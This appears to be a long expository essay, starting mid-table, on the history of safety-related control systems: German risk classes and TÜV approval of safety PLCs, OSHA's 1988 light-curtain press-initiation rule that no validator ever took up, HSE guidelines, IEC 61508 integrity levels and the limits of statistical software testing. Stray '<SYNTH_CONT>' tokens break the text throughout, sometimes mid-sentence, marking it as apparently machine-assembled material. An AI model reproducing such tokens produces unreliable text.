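| Severe injury to one or more people, or one death | Seldom to relatively frequent | Sometimes possible | 2 | 1 | – |
| Same | Seldom to relatively frequent | Hardly possible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Same | Frequent to continuous | Sometimes possible | 4 | 3 | 2 |
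| Same | Frequent to continuous | Hardly possible | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Several deaths | Seldom to relatively frequent | Any | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Several deaths | Frequent to continuous | Any | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | Any | Any | 8 | 7 | 6 |

A paper guillotine can severely injure a hand, and the operator reaches in before every cut and can hardly pull back in time if the control fails. For these conditions, the chart gives class 5 if the event is relatively likely. Kleinbreuer and colleagues put the guillotine in category 4 of EN 954-1, which they match to classes 5 and 6, and they regard classes 7 and 8 as irrelevant to machinery. A hand-loaded press would probably score the same as the guillotine, so machines from the handbook's strictest class fall in the middle of the new scale. The scale had to leave room above them because it was meant to cover everything, in Wagner's words, "from the nuclear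 power station to the household iron".

According to Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023), an account from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, DIN V 19250 was the first standard to describe risk with such a chart. It remained a prestandard, but its eight classes later contributed to the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

DIN V 19250 gives the class, and its companion prestandard on computers, DIN V VDE 0801, gives the technical measures. DIN published the companion in 1990 and amended it in 1994. It extended the TÜV handbook and arranged its measures for avoiding faults by the stages of a product's life. The requirements, which Kleinbreuer and colleagues reproduce, cover random hardware faults, design errors in hardware and software, mistakes and tampering by users, and environmental effects such as interference. Both the manufacturer and the test body had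 to work on avoiding faults, so examination began during product development.

The prestandard also accepted operating experience as evidence. A system was "well-tried in operation" if ten systems in different applications had run unmodified for at least a year and 10,000 operating hours without a safety-related fault, at a statistical confidence of 95 per cent. The user or maker had to document the versions, the hours and how they recorded faults.

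Such a record proves little by itself. If no failure occurs in a given number of hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by that number. After 10,000 failure-free hours in total, the true rate could still be one failure in 3,300 hours, which is less than five months of continuous running. Even if each of the ten systems ran for 10,000 hours, the limit would be one failure in about 33,000 hours, or just under four years. Higher categories required more hours, but for a press the record could only supplement an examination of the design.

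### How a controller won approval

According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a simple control with 32 on-off inputs and 1,000 paths through its program would take 1,362 years to test completely at 100 tests a second. The test houses therefore analysed the design first and then tested selected failures.

Faller and Schütz (1989) describe how examiners assessed safety-related programmable controllers in West Germany. The examiners began with a safety analysis to establish whether the controller's structure could reach the required safety level, and which technical and organisational measures it would need to do so. Failure tests then had to prove that the measures worked.

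This second stage is called fault insertion. If the analysis relies on a memory test to find a stuck bit, for example, the tester can force a data line to a fixed value and check whether the controller switches off its outputs, and how quickly. This is stronger evidence than a maker's statement that the self-test exists, because the self-test may contain a mistake or run too slowly. But a tester can reach the pins of a chip far more easily than the thousands of transistors inside it, so the inserted faults are only a sample of those possible. The method also provides little evidence about program errors. A tester can corrupt a correct program to see whether the checks detect the change, but this does not test for unknown mistakes the programmer has already made.

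The examiners judged each controller against German standards and guidelines and against the state of the art, which Faller and Schütz describe as the technical literature and the systems already certified. Each approval therefore helped define what later systems had to meet. This let the test houses approve software long before any European standard for programmable safety systems existed, but anything the examiners had overlooked in an early system might pass more easily in a later one.

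Faller and Schütz use the Siemens S5-115F as their example of such a controller. Siemens' *Safety Integrated Introduction* (2020) dates it to 1988, between the S5-110F (1980) and the S5-95F (1994). According to Siemens, which uses the S5-95F as its example, the classical principle is that two or more identical controllers run the same program and compare the results. By this description, they would have the same weakness to program errors as the controller that Kleinbreuer and colleagues describe.

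Pilz's company history calls the PSS 3000 of 1995 the world's first freely programmable safe control system, and Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *Pilz* (2020) repeats the claim. The Siemens dates make it doubtful, unless "freely programmable" excludes the earlier controllers in a way neither account explains. The Siemens timeline and the trade article both omit who certified these early products and which faults the testers inserted, so buyers had to rely largely on the test house's reputation.

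Siemens later dropped the second processor. In its newer controllers, one processor runs the safety logic repeatedly in different forms, and the compiler, which translates the user's program into machine code, adds the error checks automatically. Siemens lists these controllers as certified for categories 2 to 4, so Wagner's view that a single processor suited only low safety requirements no longer held.

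The wiring standard was slower to change. The German edition of the report by Kleinbreuer and colleagues, which includes a ready-made emergency stop block for a safety PLC, dates from 1997. The IEC edition of the wiring standard from the same year appears to have barred electronic logic from category 0 emergency stops.

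## The 1988 US power press rule and its validation requirement

Paragraph (h) of 29 CFR 1910.217, OSHA's standard for mechanical power presses, lets a light curtain start the press as well as stop it. The rule, introduced in 1988, made an outside check a legal condition for this function, but no organisation ever took on the work. German makers of press controls could get a similar check from test houses that were willing to approve their designs.

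### A light curtain that starts the press

In a mechanical power press, a heavy flywheel drives a ram down onto a fixed die to cut or shape metal. A clutch connects the ram to the flywheel, and a brake stops the ram. On a full-revolution press, the clutch cannot release until the stroke is complete. A part-revolution press can stop partway down, so a light curtain can protect a worker who reaches in after the stroke has started.

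A worker who loads such a press by hand typically places the metal in the die, withdraws both hands and presses two palm buttons set too far apart for one hand to cover. With presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI), the worker presses no buttons, and the controller starts the stroke once the hands have left the beams. The *Technical Report on PSDI* from Rockford Systems, a supplier of machine safeguards, illustrates a "double break" cycle, in which the worker reaches through the beams once to load the workpiece and once to retrieve it.

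PSDI makes a fault in the curtain more dangerous. Suppose the curtain falsely signals "clear" while a hand is in the die. A press controlled by palm buttons stays still because the operator cannot press both with a hand in the die. With PSDI, the false signal can start the stroke, and the curtain then cannot stop it.

Burtner and Goodrich, who prepared OSHA's published explanation of the 1988 rule, argued that the function would still improve safety overall. Operators would no longer reach for the buttons on every stroke, a movement that had caused tendonitis at one company. The curtain would also protect other people, whereas palm buttons protect only the person pressing them. In one accident they cite, a worker lost the tip of a thumb while taking parts from behind a press that a colleague was running.

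### The ban and the Interlake experiment

PSDI appeared in West Germany in 1953, and German and Swedish rules of the early 1970s permitted it. The American consensus standard of 1971, ANSI B11.1, prohibited it. OSHA adopted that standard in full the same year, which made the voluntary prohibition legally binding. The agency considered lifting the ban in 1974 but kept it, partly because European countries had facilities for approving the equipment and OSHA had none.

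In 1976 OSHA let one company, Interlake Stamping of Ohio, try PSDI on five presses under an experimental variance (permission to depart from a rule). The control system checked the press between strokes and shut it down if, for example, the brake took too long to stop the ram. Purdue University researchers studied these presses for the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). They found palm buttons no safer than the light curtain and recommended lifting the ban.

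Interlake's president told OSHA (2004), for the agency's later review of the rule, that the company had gone on to run PSDI for 26 years without an injury. In the review, OSHA counted 54 reported amputations on mechanical power presses in 2000, among perhaps 40,000 operators, while NIOSH gave a higher rate of six to seven per 1,000 workers a year. If Interlake kept five presses running with one operator each, the expected number of amputations over 26 years at these rates would be between 0.2 and 0.9. The company's record is therefore limited evidence that PSDI is safe, since an ordinary press shop of that size could easily have had no amputations in the same period.

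The European record was longer, but its size was unclear. Minster, a press manufacturer, objected that nobody really knew the accident statistics and that most European PSDI was on hydraulic presses. Burtner and Goodrich replied that speculation about such differences did not negate more than 30 years of safe use, but they gave no accident figures or numbers of presses.

OSHA received 83 comments on its 1985 proposal. All 32 press users and all 20 makers of sensing devices supported PSDI, while both unions and four of the 15 press makers opposed it. The unions wanted to keep hands out of dies altogether. Niagara, another press maker, complained that the proposal left the operator "completely at the mercy of that system".

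OSHA forecast that PSDI would raise productivity by an average of 24.3 per cent per press and save industry about $162 million a year. It estimated that installation and certification would cost $49 million to $77 million by 1991. Interlake reported a gain of 30 per cent over its first five years.

### What the rule required

OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses* (1988) allowed PSDI but did not require it, and most of the rule took effect on 13 June 1988. It applied only to part-revolution presses, and these were its main conditions:

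| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Brake | Stop the ram quickly and consistently; a monitor allows the stopping time to grow by no more than 10 per cent or 10 milliseconds, whichever is longer |
| Controls | Check the switching elements that control the stroke at least once per cycle; cancel PSDI if the press stands idle beyond a set time |
| Whole safety system | No single failure or single operating error may cause an injury at the die |
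| Light curtain | Detect objects about 32 millimetres across, with no part of the field switched off |
| Other openings | Cover them with guards or further sensing devices, interlocked so that PSDI cannot run without them |
| Installation | Place the curtain far enough away for the ram to stop before a hand reaches the die |
| Daily use | Test the safeguards at the start of each shift and after each die change |
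| Outside check | Validate the design and the installation before use, then the installed system at least once a year |

The 1985 proposal would have banned programmable controllers, to prevent anyone from making the program unsafe. One company supported the ban, arguing that input and output modules fail unpredictably and cannot be inspected. Nearly all the other commenters on this provision opposed it because manufacturers could burn the safety logic into permanent memory, which users could reach less easily than relays.

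OSHA accepted the objection. The final rule allowed programmable controllers if everything that affected safety was stored internally, where the user could not alter it. OSHA thus accepted software in a function that both stopped and started a press. The IEC's apparent ban on electronic logic in category 0 emergency stops came nine years later.

The distance between curtain and die caused the longest argument. The rule multiplies an assumed hand speed by the total delay, from the moment the curtain senses a hand until the ram stops. It then adds an allowance for how far fingers can pass through the beams before the curtain detects them. The American Metal Stamping Association worked through an example with a press that stops in 100 milliseconds. Its results imply a total delay of 160 milliseconds once the other delays are included. At 1.6 metres per second, with an allowance of 8.9 centimetres,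 the distance is

1.6 m/s × 0.160 s + 0.089 m ≈ 0.345 m.

OSHA had proposed a hand speed of 2.54 metres per second, which would have given a safety distance of 49.5 centimetres. It chose a lower speed, although a NIOSH study suggested that this would protect only half of press operators and that protecting 95 per cent would require assuming about 3.07 metres per second. Almost no commenter knew of an accident in which hand speed had mattered, and a longer reach would tire operators. The new formula also counted more of the delays, so it gave longer distances than the formula Interlake had used safely.

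### The validator's task

The rule separated certification from validation. The manufacturer certified that its design met the standard, and a validator then examined the analyses and tests and could carry out its own. The employer certified the installation, and the validator checked it before first use and at least once a year afterwards. The validator also had to approve adjustments to the brake monitor in advance. Validators had to be independent of manufacturers and employers, and OSHA had to recognise their expertise.

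Burtner and Goodrich gave three main reasons for this requirement. The European record came from countries that controlled the equipment strictly. Safety also depended on the press, brake, curtain and controls working together, which separate makers might not ensure. Finally, safeguards deteriorate, and a yearly visit would encourage employers to maintain them. More than half of the 22 general comments on outside certification supported it without reservation, and the stamping association's board had authorised its own programme.

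The National Electrical Manufacturers Association commented that workers' compensation laws shielded employers from lawsuits in most states, leaving equipment makers exposed. Other commenters warned that certification would protect neither the maker nor the certifier from liability. OSHA had no authority over liability law, and Burtner and Goodrich could only tell worried press makers that fewer accidents might mean fewer claims.

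### Fifteen years without a validator

OSHA found that it had not recognised any validators by 2004. Two organisations had written to ask for recognition, but neither answered the agency's request for more information. As a result, only Interlake could legally use PSDI on a mechanical power press, under its old variance.

Injuries continued under the older methods. Employers reported 774 injuries on mechanical power presses from 1995 to 2000, including 384 amputations and one death, and OSHA considered these reports incomplete. The most common recorded cause was a bypassed safety system. PSDI might have prevented some of these injuries, but the review found no information from which to estimate how many.

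OSHA interviewed eight people from industry and unions to find out why nobody had applied. The industry interviewees all gave the same three reasons. First, the rule did not allow any single failure to cause an injury, but a mechanical press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission, and if one of them breaks, the ram may come down whatever the controls do. Second, a validator could be sued alongside the manufacturer after an accident. Third, testing organisations usually test one kind of product against one standard, but this rule covered the press, the sensing device, the controls and the installation.

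### An impossible condition or an unattractive business

If the single-failure condition was the real obstacle, OSHA had set a requirement that no mechanical press could meet. The German testers had avoided this problem with their agreed fault exclusions. Similar exclusions for shafts and brakes, with conditions on their strength and inspection, might have enabled an American validator to give its approval.

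But the condition had caused little trouble in the 1980s. Nearly all the comments on it came from press users and device makers who objected to the words "human error", which OSHA narrowed to operating errors. Burtner and Goodrich recorded no other substantial objection. Companies may have read the condition as a general aim, or as applying only to the controls. A validator would have had to certify that a system met the literal wording, and perhaps defend that certification in court.

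The business case for becoming a validator was also poor. OSHA had assumed that yearly revalidation would make validation profitable. In 1988 it estimated that American industry had 115,000 part-revolution presses. The 2004 review estimated 10,000 to 30,000, although it used a different method and described its estimate as uncertain. Hydraulic presses, which were becoming more common, fell outside the standard, so their owners could use PSDI without a validator.

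The condition and the liability risk probably reinforced each other, since breaking a promise that no single failure can injure anyone would be expensive. The evidence does not show which mattered more. The five industry interviewees named in the review came from a stamping company, three suppliers and a trade association, so their account of why testing laboratories stayed away is second-hand. No validator assessed a press under the rule, so nobody learned how strictly one would have applied the condition.

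One of the four options that OSHA considered in 2002 would have removed the single-failure condition and kept the validators. The laboratories' response could have helped show whether the wording of that condition had been the main obstacle to their applying, or whether liability and the small market were the likelier explanation.

Several commenters wanted to drop outside validation. NIOSH noted that OSHA did not require it for other press safeguards, which were involved in far more injuries. An Illinois state agency argued that stopping a press was more critical than starting it, and that light curtains could already stop presses without validation. This argument does not account for the protection that palm buttons provide when a curtain fails. But Europe had also relaxed the model that OSHA copied. By 2004 a European directive had replaced the Swedish and German rules. According to the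 review, it let makers of presses and light curtains either certify their own products or use an outside body.

### The rule since 2004

In 2004, OSHA decided to replace the whole press standard with the 2001 edition of ANSI B11.1 or something similar. That edition permits PSDI and doesn't require validation. Five of the nine commenters had recommended it, including Judy Goodrich, who had helped write the 1988 explanation before leaving the agency.

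The replacement has not happened. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration June 4, 2007* (2007), a notice about updating the standard, still described validation as a requirement. According to OSHA's list of notices on paragraph (h), the agency revoked Interlake's variance in March 2014, which ended the only legal use of PSDI on mechanical power presses. OSHA issued another notice on updating the standard in July 2021, and The Fabricator, a metalworking magazine, reported in its coverage that no third party had yet sought approval.

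The paragraph apparently remained in force in 2026. In September 2025 OSHA published a notice on extending its permission to collect the paperwork the PSDI rule requires, as it had every few years since at least 2007. In June 2026 that notice was still the newest on OSHA's list for the press standard.

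## The British safety regulator's guidelines and IEC 61508

In 1987 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued guidelines for computers in any safety-related role. Companies could depart from them if they made their equipment safe in another way. OSHA's press rule of 1988, by contrast, made an outside check compulsory for one function on one kind of machine. The HSE guidelines led to IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems.

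HSE started in 1981 with a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*. Brazendale recalls that it pointed out how traditional approaches to industrial safety would have to change. In August 1984 HSE consulted widely on three draft documents, which Bell (1986) described in *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*. The guidelines were published in June 1987, according to *Safety related programmable electronic systems* (Bell, Clark and Pearson, 1988).

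Companies had begun using computers for safety before the guidelines appeared. The ILO Encyclopaedia's article *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written in the 1990s, lists what went wrong when they first did so. They planned the change poorly, specified safety requirements inadequately and had no proper procedures for validating software. Their documents did not always match what was in the plant.

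### Advice without legal force

Jones, a specialist in HSE's technology division, explained the guidelines to chemical engineers in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*. The guidelines had three main elements. Configuration is the arrangement of the channels, which determines whether something else can still make the plant safe when the computer fails. Reliability concerns how often the hardware breaks down. Overall quality covers the care people take in specifying, programming, installing and maintaining the system, which is the main defence against systematic failures.

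A company following the guidelines would assess the hazards, identify the safety requirements and decide how much safety it needed. It would then design the system, audit the design with a series of increasingly detailed questions, and check the result against the safety specification.

Jones called the guidelines a code of good practice but not *the* code. An inspector who found a dangerous weakness might suggest a remedy from them, but the company could choose another that worked as well. If the company did nothing, HSE could take enforcement action against it under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 because of the danger, not for departing from the guidelines. This kind of scheme could not stall for lack of a validator, as OSHA's did, but it relied on companies being able to judge their own systems.

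Jones reported that "a remarkable number of companies" did not adequately understand the systems they were using. HSE was most worried about small and medium-sized firms, because they did not understand the electronics themselves and probably hired a contractor who did not understand the chemical process.

HSE had also begun to log accidents and incidents that involved computer control. Of the first fifty or so reports, which covered only a few months, about half involved software problems, including poor specifications and unauthorised changes to programs. About a third involved operators misunderstanding the computers, about a third involved maintenance, and only a tenth involved faults in the computer hardware. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one incident could have several causes.

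Jones concluded that until the computer industry could validate software much better, designers should assume that it contained faults and design the whole system accordingly. A builder who took this advice would keep a way of stopping the machine that did not depend on software, as European builders did with their relays.

### Thirty-four incidents

HSE published a more detailed analysis in 1995 in a booklet called *Out of control*. It kept the analysis unchanged in the second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003). The sample was 34 incidents involving control systems of all technologies. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the booklet summarises the causes of 22 incidents in addition to those it describes more fully. HSE assigned each incident a primary cause and placed that cause in one phase of the system's life. Brazendale gives the percentages,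 from which the numbers of incidents follow:

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

People often cite the study as finding that 60 per cent of the failures were "built in" before the system went into use. That figure seems to cover only specification and design, which account for 20 incidents, or 59 per cent. Adding installation and commissioning, which also come before use, raises the total to 22 incidents, or 65 per cent.

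Wilson and Black's *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (1997) describes a specification error in the program controlling a chemical reactor. Whenever a fault occurred, the program left every controlled variable as it was and sounded an alarm. It also had to increase the cooling water flow immediately after a catalyst was added. One day a fault occurred just after the catalyst was added, so the computer kept the cooling water at its earlier, low flow. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the reactor's contents into the air.

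The program did what its specification required, so it would have passed a test against that specification. A hazard analysis had not prevented the accident either. Wilson and Black suggest somebody should have asked what "freeze on fault" would do at each stage of the process. The same question applies to the safety PLC that Kleinbreuer and colleagues describe, which users could set to keep the old value of a faulty signal.

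Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant. If the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the true share of specification errors could have been from about 27 to 61 per cent. The incidents may also have been unrepresentative, since regulators are more likely to hear about dramatic accidents than about machines that stop for no reason. Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. An investigator could blame the reactor accident on the specification, on the hazard analysis or on the programmer who failed to query an odd instruction.

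Brazendale replied that other studies, especially of software, had also traced most faults to the specification. Jones's log is consistent with this, since few of its incidents were attributed to hardware. Neither source shows how often control systems fail, because neither includes a count of the systems that ran without trouble.

### From guidelines to an international standard

Feedback on the 1987 guidelines showed demand for a standard that any industry could use. The International Electrotechnical Commission took up the work as draft IEC 1508, and Ron Bell of HSE chaired its working group on functional safety, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Bell, Ron*. The German prestandard on computers also influenced the draft. Brazendale found the draft's hardware part similar in concept to the prestandard, which the TÜV associations were already using to certify safety PLCs.

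In July 1995 the IEC was due to send all seven parts of the standard to its national committees, and Brazendale expected final publication in 1996 and 1997. The first parts were published in 1998 and the last in 2000. Wilson of HSE and Black of the oil company BP attributed most of the committee's difficulties to law and custom. Countries had different legal rules on risk and different relations with their regulators. Companies feared having to rebuild existing plants to meet the new standard. Some countries also argued that safety management lay outside the group's task, so the committee reworded that section and renamed it "management of functional safety".

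The committee often settled disputes by wording the standard to allow several methods, sometimes with the alternatives in an annex. Wilson and Black warned readers not to assume that all the options were equal, or that each would satisfy the law in every country. The standard did not set a level of acceptable risk, because that depended on national law and policy.

The IEC made IEC 61508 a basic safety publication, meaning that other IEC standards had to adopt its principles. Although worries about software had prompted the standard, it applies to relays as well as computers. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reports that IEC 61508 had replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis of HSE's advice that year. The IEC published a second edition in 2010 and later began work on a third.

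### Life cycle and integrity levels

Under IEC 61508, a safety system has a life cycle that runs from first concept to decommissioning. Each phase has an objective and produces documents that the next phase uses. For the emergency stop on a press, engineers first analyse the hazards at the die. They then specify which movements must stop, how quickly and in which operating modes, and decide which equipment will stop them. After designing and installing that equipment, they validate the stop on the machine. Anyone who later changes the system must assess how the change affects safety and return to the appropriate phase.

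This procedure gives people several chances to notice a missing operating mode. The engineer who writes the specification should list the inching mode, the programmer should trace each instruction back to that list, and the person validating the press should try the button while inching. All three can still forget the mode, especially if they work from the same incomplete list.

The required strength of the safety function is called its safety integrity level, or SIL. Engineers derive it from the risk, so the level is higher when the harm would be worse or more likely without protection. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, with separate scales for functions needed often and those needed rarely. HSE's *Control systems* puts the dividing line at one demand a year.

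| SIL | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The drafts gave the first scale in failures per year, from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1. The published version gave it in failures per hour, which changed the limits very little because a year has 8,760 hours, close to 10,000.

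An emergency stop that operators press twelve times a year is rated on the hourly scale. Of the circuits Hauke and colleagues analysed, the one with a single contactor has a failure rate in the SIL 1 range, and the one with a safety relay and two monitored contactors is in the SIL 3 range. A circuit must also meet other conditions before its builder can claim a SIL.

### What the failure rate includes

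The calculation covers random hardware failures. Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect, has a large effect on the result. Suppose a controller has two dangerous hardware failures per million hours. Its self-tests find 90 per cent of them almost at once and shut the machine down. The other 10 per cent, or 0.2 per million hours, stay hidden until the yearly proof test, when a technician checks the whole function. A hidden failure lasts half a year on average, so the probability that the controller has failed when somebody needs it is

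0.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0009.

This probability is in the SIL 3 range for rare use. If the self-tests find only 60 per cent of the failures, it rises to about 0.0035, and the controller drops to SIL 2. The formula does not account for mistakes in the program, so a controller whose program jumps around the emergency stop block gets the same figure as one without the jump.

The drafters knew that such figures could mislead. Brazendale mentions the danger of "the numbers game" and lists several limits on what a designer could claim. For SIL 3 or 4, a prediction based on counting parts had to be backed by accurate failure data for components with long use in similar conditions. Designers could not claim that any single system would fail less often than once in 100,000 demands. They also could not claim that an ordinary control system would fail less often than once in ten years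 if it had not gone through the standard's process, whatever its records showed.

The draft also treated microprocessors more strictly than simple parts. Type A components have predictable failure modes and good failure data, and type B components, such as microprocessors, do not. A SIL 3 system using type A components without extensive self-tests had to tolerate one fault. A system using type B components had to tolerate two faults without such tests and one with them.

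Designers could reduce testing by adding hardware. For SIL 2, a table in the draft allowed a single processor with an external watchdog if its self-tests had high coverage and a technician carried out a proof test every six months. With two processors, either of which could shut the equipment down, the proof-test interval was two months without self-tests and 36 months with high-coverage self-tests. Adding the second processor also made false shutdowns more frequent, because either one could stop the plant by mistake. In the draft, the estimated time between false shutdowns was about 0.8 years with two well-tested processors, compared with 1.6 years for one.

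### Judging software by how people made it

A program has no wear rate to use in these calculations, so Part 3 of the standard deals with how developers work. They must write down the safety functions completely and unambiguously, trace each one through the design, plan the tests, and record the results for every version they issue. They must also control changes and protect the finished program from unauthorised modification.

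Tables then rank techniques by SIL. This extract comes from the 1995 draft, where R means recommended and HR highly recommended:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Semi-formal methods | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Structured methodology | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Modular approach | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Design and coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |

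With formal methods, developers describe a program in mathematical notation so they can prove statements about it, such as that the output is always off when the stop input is off. Semi-formal methods use diagrams with fixed meanings, such as a chart of the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another. A modular program consists of small parts that a reviewer can check separately.

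The ratings in the extract differ surprisingly little from one SIL to the next, although the permitted hardware failure rate falls tenfold at each step. Three of the five techniques have the same rating at SIL 2, 3 and 4, as do the semi-formal methods. The full standard has many more tables and expects greater rigour at higher levels, but it does not derive any of these ratings from measured failure rates.

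Someone other than the designers must also assess whether the system is safe enough. Wilson and Black expected most assessors to come from within the same organisation, with outsiders only for the highest levels or the most serious consequences. In the published standard, an independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3 the choice depends partly on how new and complex the design is. These requirements were milder than OSHA's, which called for outside validation of every press that used the function.

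### Three divided by the hours

It would be simpler to run the program for a long time and count its failures. The arithmetic shows how long that would take.

Assume that failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T.

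After a test of T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run of that length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, testers therefore need about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, or 3,400 years.

For separate demands, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on each demand. The same reasoning gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p, so a claim that p is 10⁻³ needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

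| To show at least | Failure-free running time | Or clean trials, for rare use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 34 years | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 340 years | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 3,400 years | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 34,000 years | 30,000 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ T to about 4.7 ÷ T. If a programmer then fixes the fault, the corrected program counts as new and its record starts at zero.

A thousand controllers running day and night would together accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours in three and a half years, which is realistic for the built-in software of a popular safety PLC. But the maker must leave that software unchanged and learn of every dangerous failure. The record is also little evidence of how reliable the user's own program is, since that program may exist on only one machine.

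### Ten systems for a year

The German criterion for "well-tried in operation" looks weak on this scale. Even if each of its ten systems ran for 10,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three times the limit for SIL 1.

Kleinbreuer and colleagues recommended the criterion for a different purpose, as a particularly useful way to show that software or complex electronics contained no significant design faults. It can expose frequent faults but may miss rare ones. If a fault would cause a dangerous failure once in ten years on an average machine, there is about a 32 per cent chance that ten machines will each run for 10,000 hours without showing it. Using ten different applications makes unusual conditions more likely to occur, although each application then contributes only a tenth of the hours.

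Brazendale describes a fault that stayed hidden for six years at a computer-controlled chemical plant. A reactor gas valve opened by itself, and noxious gas escaped through a ruptured vent line. Investigators found that the installers had left out one ground connection in the control system's output interface, so a circuit card could respond to messages meant for another card. The fault affected two valves and had existed since the system first went into service, but only a particular combination of plant states triggered it. Six years of continuous running is more than 50,000 hours, five times the German minimum for operating hours.

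### Debugging has diminishing returns

Testers usually correct the faults they find, so an estimate of the program's reliability should perhaps reflect the improvement. Reliability growth models are meant to provide such an estimate from the times between successive failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied such a model to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later corrections remove faults that rarely caused failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce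 a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault may be.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an aviation requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. At that rate, with 10,000 copies on test, one failure would take about 114 years to appear. They also examined an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

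Aircraft need far lower failure rates than most machines, so these figures overstate the problem for a stop button. Butler and Finelli also found an exception that suits emergency stops. If a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can supply them quickly, a short test can cover centuries of use. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the aviation target would take only 16 days.

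If operators pressed an emergency stop twelve times a year, a program that fails on one press in about 14,000 would fail to stop the machine once in ten million hours, the highest failure rate allowed for SIL 3. Supporting a claim that the program meets this limit takes about 41,000 trials without a failure. A test rig that simulates a press every ten seconds could finish them in less than five days, whereas normal use would take 3,400 years.

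But the trials have to resemble real presses of the stop button. If the program skips the stop block in inching mode and the rig never enters that mode, no number of trials will reveal the mistake. The controller also keeps scanning its inputs and updating its memory between presses, so a counter that overflows after seven weeks will not overflow in a ten-second trial. Testers would need to know how often the machine is in each state when somebody presses the button, and if they knew every relevant state, they would probably have included the missing one in the specification.

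Littlewood and Strigini stress the further difficulty that software is discontinuous, so a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. An engineer who loads a steel beam to ten tonnes learns something about how it behaves at nine, but a program that stops the press correctly with one combination of inputs may fail when a single bit is different.

They also reject the simple advice to build the system in hardware, because a circuit of equal complexity would be just as hard to validate. They concede that hardware may discourage complexity, which could make design mistakes less likely, an advantage that relay circuits had.

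### Whether good practice supports a number

If testing cannot support the higher claims, those claims depend largely on the technique tables. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that evidence of good engineering practice could not demonstrate very high reliability. Combining it with test results helps, but not enough. They also thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when everything else in a risk assessment has them.

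As this objection shows, a SIL in IEC 61508 means different things for hardware and software. When a maker says that a safety PLC meets SIL 3, a customer may take this to mean fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. For the hardware, a calculation supports that reading. For the software, the label means that the developers used the techniques the standard lists for SIL 3 and that an assessor agreed they had. Nobody has shown that programs developed this way fail at the stated rate, or that they fail a tenth as often as SIL 2 programs.

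Other standards have avoided the number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage from the aviation software standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The paper also reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. That edition acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, and SIL 4 has the most demanding reliability target.

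Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to provide a software failure rate. The ILO Encyclopaedia article says that quantifying the failure probability of complex systems with software is difficult and often impossible. No method had won wide acceptance, so software assurance relied on procedures. Leaving software out of the calculation does seem more honest than inventing a figure, but it does not justify giving hardware and software the same label.

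A second reply is that if most failures start with the specification, reviews and careful change control deal with the real problem, while a test based on the wrong specification will pass. Tests find ordinary programming mistakes every day, so Wilson and Black go too far when they write that testing will not reveal a systematic error. But tests do miss mistakes that the tester shares with the designer, and HSE's incidents suggest that these are common.

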